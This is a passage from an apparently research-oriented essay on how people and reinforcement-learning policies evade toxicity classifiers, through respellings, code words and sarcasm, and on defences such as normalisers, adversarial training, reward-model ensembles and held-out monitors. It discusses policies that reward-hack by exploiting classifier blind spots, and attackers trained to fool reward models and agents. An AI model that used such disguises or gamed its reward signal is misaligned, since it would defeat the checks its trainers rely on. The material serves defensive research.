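A disguise works because of what the classifier learned, no matter who wrote it. Classifiers also tend to share weaknesses, since they often learn from similar data. Zhu and colleagues designed their disguised texts to fool three small classifiers, then tried them on four others. Of the texts based on Wikipedia comments, Meta's Llama Guard missed 77 percent, Detoxify 36 percent and OpenAI's moderation service 22 percent. NeMo Guardrails, a safety tool that ran on GPT-3.5, missed 9 percent. (Some of these misses probably have nothing to do with the disguise, because classifiers also miss plainly written abuse.)

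*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) reports similar weaknesses in commercial services, general language models and specialised classifiers. Accuracy fell by 10 to 45 percentage points on disguised text, and OpenAI's service was 51 percent accurate on look-alike letters, little better than chance. A human tactic that works against so many classifiers will probably also work against the next one used as a reward.

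But a policy does not always try a tactic that would succeed, as the experiments with bogus mathematics answers showed. Given the spread between 9 and 77 percent, a tactic's record against one classifier is also only a rough guide to how it will do against another.

The disguises in the policy's training data also make a match more likely, because they give human tactics a head start.

A classifier may have learned from the same disguises, though, so it is likely to catch the very common respellings that the policy is likely to try. A respelling that hardly anyone uses may get past the classifier, but the policy may never write it. The best candidates are therefore disguises common enough for the policy to produce but rare enough for the classifier to miss. Recent slang is a good candidate when the reward comes from an old classifier, because the policy's training text may include several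 years of disguises that are missing from the classifier's training data.

Seeing a disguise in text isn't always enough for a model to use it. The untrained model in Kang and colleagues' study respelled toxic replies poorly, but it had only 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

### Why they might not

People disguise insults in ways that other people can still read, but a policy rewarded only for low toxicity scores is not rewarded for keeping its text readable. This makes the human record a less reliable guide to what the policy will do. The record is more reliable if a second model checks that the insult is still there, because the insult must then stay recognizable to that model.

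Fillies and colleagues describe algospeak as language meant to exclude machines rather than people. A policy rewarded by two models has to get past one while remaining clear to the other, the judge, with no human reader involved. If the judge can decode strings of odd characters that most people would give up on, the policy may drift toward disguises that look nothing like the ones people use. Researchers would need human readers to tell whether such outputs count as evasion.

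Another objection is that a code word needs a community, and a policy has nobody with whom to agree on a meaning. Users who promote eating disorders have taken over harmless tags such as "#edsheeran", which work only because enough people know their second meaning.

Even simulated agents with a partner rarely developed a code. In one scenario of the follow-up simulation by Cai and colleagues, two agents had to tell each other a four-digit password without mentioning numbers, and the share of digits they conveyed stayed low. The researchers note that the agents mostly used everyday language because their instructions didn't tell them to develop a symbolic code.

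The design made a shared code unlikely anyway. Unlike forum users, who can look up last week's posts, the agents didn't keep their conversations from round to round. They did keep their written strategies, but a code word would be lost unless an agent happened to write it into one.

A policy can reuse an existing code word instead of inventing one. Ungless and colleagues list "alphabet mafia", for the LGBTQ+ community, among the substitutions used on TikTok. A judge trained on text that includes such expressions can already interpret them, but it can't learn a newly invented one unless researchers train it along with the policy. Without that joint training, policies should be more likely to reuse existing code words than to create new ones.

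People and policies also search for disguises in different ways. Reddit alone holds more than 5 billion comments, written by people with different slang and interests. Kang and colleagues trained their policy for one pass over about 12,000 contexts with eight replies to each, or roughly 98,000 replies, which is far too few to explore everything people have tried. A policy should therefore be slower to find a rare trick, but constant scoring should make it much quicker to exploit one that works.

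This difference matters less early in training, when the policy still writes much like its starting model, so the first disguises it finds should be familiar ones. If the KL penalty is weak and the run is long, the policy can drift further from human habits as training continues.

Outside toxicity, some evidence suggests that trained attackers go beyond what people find. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that a policy trained to attack the company's own browser agent found strategies absent from both its human testing campaign and outside reports. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a later attacker succeeded in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people. Both policies had to make an AI agent follow hidden instructions, which is a different task from hiding an insult from a classifier. The first could also test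 its attacks in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which gave it far more feedback than a toxicity score provides.

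## Which defences work against both people and policies?

A website that filters comments and a researcher who trains a policy can use the same classifier, but they can't respond to evasion in the same ways:

| | Platform | Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Many people with their own aims | One policy, which the trainer can restore to an earlier version |
| Why an insult might survive | The writer wants someone to read it | The reward pays for it, or the starting model often wrote it |
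| Feedback to the writer | Usually whether a post stayed up | A score for every output |
| Response to a successful trick | Update the filter while people keep posting | Stop, change the reward and start again |
| Effect of a false alarm | Someone loses a harmless post | The policy learns to avoid a harmless word or subject |

The policy's main advantage over people is that it gets more tries. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt produces about a million scores, so a weakness that one output in 100,000 exploits would come up about ten times. Spammers who tested messages on their own Hotmail accounts had far fewer tries, and an email provider can close such accounts. A trainer can't withhold the scores in the same way, because the policy learns from them.

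The trainer's main advantage over a platform is control over the rest of the reward. When Wen and colleagues removed the reward for toxic meaning but kept the same classifier, their policy wrote far fewer toxic replies. A platform can't remove a user's reason for insulting someone. A better classifier matters most when the trainer has to reward hostile content, for example to train a policy that writes dialogue for villains.

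### Undoing the disguise before scoring

*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) put a normaliser in front of Perspective. The normaliser searched each comment for 23 toxic words and phrases, allowing for look-alike characters, repeated letters, and spaces or punctuation inside a word. It replaced every match with the plain spelling and passed the result to Perspective.

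The normaliser was tested on 24 toxic comments about politics and climate change, with 1,000 disguised versions of each comment at each of two levels of disguise. Without the normaliser, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter level and 22 at the heavier one. With it, the average stayed within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the lighter level and 20 at the heavier one, and the largest drop was 0.26.

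The test favoured the normaliser because its word list came from the same 24 comments and every disguise was one of the three kinds it could undo. The researchers left swapped letters, as in "idoit", for later work. In the harder test by Le and colleagues, human respellings usually succeeded despite three normalisers.

The normaliser roughly doubled the processing time. Its false alarm rate is unknown, because the researchers didn't test it on ordinary harmless comments. A program that ignores spaces and punctuation can wrongly find "moron" in "wherever I am, or on the way", unless it also checks where words begin.

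A second filter dealt with false alarms from negation. Perspective scored a comment that some voters "are NOT idiots" at 0.86, and at 0.25 after the filter deleted "NOT idiots". But evaders could exploit this filter with sarcasm, since it would also delete the insult from "well, they're clearly not idiots".

Normalisers suit both websites and training, but they only work on surface disguise. A trainer can also penalise disguised spellings, whatever they mean. Huertas-García and colleagues trained a model to find disguised words in five languages and identify the technique used. Its F1 score was 88, although the disguises came from the researchers' own simulator. A policy loses little if it has to spell words normally, but penalising every disguised word on TikTok would hit the many people who disguise harmless ones.

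### Reading characters instead of whole words

Lees and colleagues tested their character-level redesign of Perspective on English comments in which a program had replaced up to half the letters. The program used symbols or strings that a person might still read as the original letter, and it could also replace vowels with asterisks or delete them. The researchers compared the new model with the old Perspective and two models with fixed vocabularies.

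All four models did about equally well on undisguised comments. The redesigned model did best at every level of disguise, but all four got worse as the disguise grew heavier.

The researchers then trained the new model further on comments with 30 percent of the letters replaced. This fully restored its performance. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, it scored the toxic one higher 86.0 percent of the time. One of the fixed-vocabulary models reached 84.5 percent after the same kind of training, so the character-level design added only about 1.5 points when both models had learned from disguised comments. The researchers caution that their random substitutions don't represent what evaders write.

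The design does little to help detect implied toxicity. On a test of subtle abuse such as microaggressions, the new model ranked pairs correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A fixed-vocabulary model did equally well. The new model did much better on hateful uses of emoji, reaching about 90 percent accuracy after training on examples.

Such a model is fast enough to use as a reward. The smaller version handled 1,000 requests a second on a single chip, so it could score a million outputs in about 17 minutes. False alarms are a bigger concern. In Korean and Japanese, the model was no better than chance at ranking toxic sentences above harmless ones that contained the word for "homosexual". A website could send such sentences to a human moderator, but a policy trained on these scores would learn to avoid the subject.

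### Training on disguised examples

Zhu and colleagues added disguised toxic texts to the training data of two classifiers, DistilBERT and Detoxify. This greatly reduced misses but increased false alarms on harmless texts that attack programs had altered to look toxic. The researchers then added altered harmless texts as well, repeating them until they balanced the toxic ones:

| Classifier | Added training texts | Misses on disguised toxic texts | False alarms on altered harmless texts | F1 on ordinary comments |
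|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 75.0% | 56.4% | 81.4 |
| | Disguised toxic | 14.6% | 75.1% | 80.4 |
| | Disguised toxic and altered harmless | 16.3% | 53.0% | 82.0 |
| Detoxify | None | 54.3% | 1.6% | 84.0 |
| | Disguised toxic | 23.3% | 23.0% | 82.8 |
| | Disguised toxic and altered harmless | 22.9% | 4.0% | 82.4 |

A classifier trained only on toxic examples of disguised text can learn to treat disguise itself as a sign of toxicity. Adding harmless disguised examples corrected most of this in Detoxify, with almost no increase in missed toxic texts. The size of the correction is uncertain because Detoxify's false alarm rates are all multiples of 1 in 126, so they apparently come from only 126 texts.

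The quality of the disguised texts mattered little. The researchers had filtered out texts that were ungrammatical, unnatural or no longer toxic, but training on an equal number of unfiltered texts reduced misses almost as much. The training and test texts came from the same 25 attack methods, so these results don't show how well the classifiers would detect a new kind of disguise.

*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* tested that with nine kinds of disguise. Seven changed spellings or abbreviated words. The other two began the text with random harmless words or a claim that the writer was an expert. The researchers disguised harmless texts in the same ways, so a classifier couldn't succeed by treating every disguise as toxic.

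Training a classifier on one disguise often did not help it detect the others. A classifier trained on repeated letters was 84 percent accurate on that disguise but about 50 percent accurate on each of the others, which is no better than guessing. Training on missing letters generalized better, with about 80 percent accuracy on swapped, inserted and masked letters, but accuracy was still at chance for text with something added in front.

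The researchers also trained a classifier on the nine disguises one after another, as a platform might when new tricks appear. It lost accuracy on the earlier disguises as it learned later ones. By the end, its accuracy on inserted characters, the first disguise it had learned, was 54 percent, compared with 81 percent for a classifier trained on that disguise alone. Its average over all nine was 65.6 percent.

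Keeping some old examples prevented most of the forgetting. After each new disguise, the researchers' method replayed stored examples of earlier ones and trained the classifier to represent them much as it had before. Average accuracy rose to 83.3 percent, close to the 86.4 percent reached by training on all nine disguises together. The order of the disguises made little difference.

Forgetting may be an even bigger problem for a trainer than for a platform. Spammers took years to return to some old techniques, but each new training run normally begins with the same starting model, which can still produce all the disguises it learned from human text. If the retrained classifier has forgotten how to detect one of them, the new policy can use it from the first step.

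### Language models that read the context

A language model can use the surrounding text to work out what a disguised word means. Firoozfar and colleagues asked three language models whether posts contained coded language, without describing the tactics to them. The models were right 79 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for two older kinds of classifier and 55 percent for answering "no" every time. The older classifiers were tested on posts collected with keywords that were missing from their training data, much like a filter when a new code word appears.

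Describing all 11 classes of disguise to the language models raised their accuracy to 83 or 84 percent, but narrower descriptions sometimes lowered it. One scheme, designed for disguised names in Chinese, reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 78.5 to 76.6 percent. A platform that tells its moderation model to look for particular tactics may therefore make it worse at noticing others.

Recent language models can also handle some surface disguises without a normaliser. In the misinformation experiment by Fillies and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate did not fall significantly as non-word respellings or emoji replaced more of a sentence, though code words still evaded detection.

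A moderator may miss fewer toxic texts only because it flags more of everything. Of the four moderators that Zhu and colleagues tested, NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest disguised toxic texts, but it also flagged 60 percent of the altered harmless ones. Llama Guard missed the most toxic texts and flagged only 3 percent of the harmless ones. The harmless texts were deliberately hard to classify, so false alarms on ordinary comments should be much rarer.

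Implied toxicity remains difficult to detect. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implied hate speech into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds. Simple classifiers can handle the shallow kind, whose hidden meaning has become public knowledge. The paper argues that specially trained classifiers and language-model reasoning both have clear limits on the other two, partly because most methods treat them alike. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. Even the newer models that Kang and colleagues tested missed most of the toxic replies their policy produced, though the models did not see the surrounding conversation.

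A trainer can always give the filter the conversation around a response, because the prompt is already there. A language model may be too expensive for a large website to run on every comment. The website could run it only on comments that a cheaper classifier scores as borderline, but this would miss well-hidden insults, which the classifier scores as clearly safe.

A language model used as the reward can also make mistakes that the policy can exploit, as the models judging mathematics answers did. Reading more context helps it avoid some of these mistakes, but the policy can still search for the rest.

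### Combining several reward models

If one classifier misses a disguise, another may catch it. Suppose each of five classifiers independently misses a respelling 30 percent of the time. If the reward uses the highest of their toxicity scores, the respelling gets through only when all five miss it, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time. But using the highest score also produces more false positives. If each classifier flags 2 percent of harmless texts, also independently, at least one will flag a harmless text almost 10 percent of the time.

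The calculation depends on the errors being independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses the related method of averaging the scores. If the reward models' errors are unbiased and independent, a policy trained on the average approaches the best achievable true reward. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, so four times as many models would halve the bound. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the best one for that biased average, however many models are used. So averaging could remove mistakes that only one classifier makes, but not mistakes they all make, such as missing sarcasm.

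In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how independent reward models are in practice. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then turned each one into five reward models, again with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factual news summaries.

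On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate. Once a policy had trained against one of them, they disagreed much more about its outputs, especially if they came from different original models. Combining five reward models therefore helped, and it helped most when the five came from different original models. In one test, either a single reward model or a group of five chose the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger model compared that choice with the starting model's summary. The larger model preferred the choice 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five from the same original model, and 90 percent with five from different ones.

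But the policies also found tricks that all the reward models scored highly. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, although only 8 percent of the answers in the reward models' training data were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. The factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to be wrong.

The factual summary task is the closest parallel to a toxicity reward, because its reward also came from a classifier trained on single examples rather than comparisons. Combining reward models helped least on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models led the policy to the same easy strategy of writing very little. Several toxicity classifiers would similarly all score an empty reply as safe.

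*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on school mathematics problems. Using several evaluators made the reward curve smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had apparently found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

A website can also combine classifiers, and it may gain more than a reinforcement learning setup would, since people can't test messages against the combination thousands of times as a policy can. In either setting, classifiers trained on different kinds of data should help more than several copies trained on the same comments.

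Using one larger reward model instead is no guarantee either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tested overrated the outputs they scored highest. Size did help when models with different origins were combined, since the larger evaluator's scores fell only for policies trained on combinations of the smallest models.

The KL penalty works alongside these methods. It mainly discourages disguises that the starting model rarely uses, and it doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. In the same experiments, combined reward models gave better results for a given amount of drift from the starting model. Platforms have no equivalent of the KL penalty because they can't penalize people for changing how they write.

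### Training against an attacker

Instead of waiting for a policy to find the reward model's mistakes, a trainer can train another policy to look for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with reward models for general answer quality. Their attacker tries to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second model scores very low. It earns

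$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the scores from the target and the second model. The threshold $T$ is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to that prompt. The weight $\lambda$, for which the researchers tried values from 8 to 12, sets how strongly the attacker tries to displease the second model. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

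Suppose this method is applied to toxicity classifiers, where each score is 1 minus the toxicity score, $T$ is 0.7 and $\lambda$ is 10. A harmless reply that scores 0.98 on the target and 0.95 on the second classifier earns a reward of −8.5. A sarcastic insult that both classifiers miss, with scores of 0.80 and 0.80, earns −7.2. A respelled insult that scores 0.90 and 0.10 earns −0.1. The attacker therefore learns to respell insults, and the method finds mistakes that the target makes and the second classifier doesn't.

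The attacks worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the model had wrongly preferred the attacker's answer in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases, respectively. An older method that replaces words with synonyms succeeded in at most 20 percent of cases. The attacks used tricks that few people would think of trying. The first model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

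The attacks hardly worked on reward models other than their target. But the attacker received more reward for answers that a second reward model scored low, so this result doesn't show that reward models rarely share weaknesses.

To repair a reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with ordinary good answers, added the pairs to the original training data and retrained the model from scratch. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired model. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies could train on the repaired model for two to three times as many steps before their answers stopped improving on the starting model's. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

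The repair mostly delayed reward hacking and improved the best policy only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 of the attacker's answers made results worse, probably because the answers were too similar.

Bukharin and colleagues could label the attacker's answers as bad without human review, because answers that caused unusually large disagreement between their models were usually poor. But two toxicity classifiers can also disagree because the second one raises a false alarm, perhaps on a harmless sentence about gay people. Adding that sentence to the training data as toxic would teach the target the same mistake. People should therefore check at least a sample of the attacker's outputs before the classifier learns from them.

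A trainer could go further and update the attacker and the classifier in turn throughout training, but this needs a reliable source of correct labels. Bukharin and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind that was limited to tasks such as school mathematics, where a rule can check the answer, whereas no rule can check whether a remark is a veiled insult. The classifier could also stop recognising old disguises, and it would learn little from an attacker that keeps repeating one trick.

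A platform can also train an attacker against its own filter instead of waiting for users to find the weaknesses. The results will be most useful if the attacker writes text that people could read and might post. Anyone training a policy needs to cover unreadable text as well, because the policy may produce it.

### Checking for evasion during training

A trainer can also keep a second classifier out of the reward and use it only to check the outputs. If the reward keeps rising while the second classifier detects more toxicity, the policy is probably exploiting mistakes in the classifier used for the reward. The trainer can then return to an earlier version of the policy.

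The second classifier should be trained on different data from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with two larger models, one trained on the same human preferences as the reward models and one trained without them. The model trained without them revealed more reward hacking, and its results got worse as the policy drifted further from its starting model. The other model shared some of the reward models' mistakes and rated the policies too highly. Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same online comments could similarly miss the same sarcasm.

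A capable language model is not necessarily a good enough judge. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model had an 83 percent success rate when humans judged them, but 24 percent when Llama 405B, a large Meta model, did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language models used as judges.

Someone therefore has to read the outputs, particularly those with low toxicity scores. If one output in 200 contains a hidden insult, a person must read about 600 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, which would take a trainer a few hours. If the trainer repeatedly uses the results to adjust the reward, the check stops being independent, because the policy starts learning to pass it too.

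Users already give platforms this kind of check by reporting content, and Jian and colleagues collected their Chinese texts from such reports. Users are less likely to report a message when everyone in a group understands its code word and approves of the message, and nobody outside the group understands the word.

### Do defences that failed against people also fail against policies?

Blocking specific forms fails against both people and policies if they still gain from hiding something. Instagram users replaced blocked tags with new spellings, and a policy trained on mathematics problems switched from one bogus answer to another. But if toxic meaning doesn't raise the reward, a policy gains little by finding a new respelling when its usual one stops working.

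Leaving a filter unchanged should be riskier in training than in use against people. Many spammers seem never to have reacted to SpamAssassin's rules, but every update to a policy depends on the classifier's score. A classifier that has worked well on a website for years may therefore fail quickly as a reward, especially if the policy also earns reward for hostile content.

Classifiers given too little context have also failed against both people and policies, as the crowd workers and the policy trained by Kang and colleagues showed. A trainer can fix this by giving the classifier the whole prompt. A platform can give it the conversation, but often can't tell it what the members of a group know about one another.

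Broad rules that failed on websites may work in training. On a website, a ban on all disguised spellings would remove posts by sex educators and abuse survivors, and a filter that treats every borderline remark as toxic would anger many users. A trainer can accept more false alarms if the policy has other good ways to say the same thing. But a broad rule does harm when it makes the policy avoid a whole subject, so the trainer has to check which subjects it has stopped writing about.
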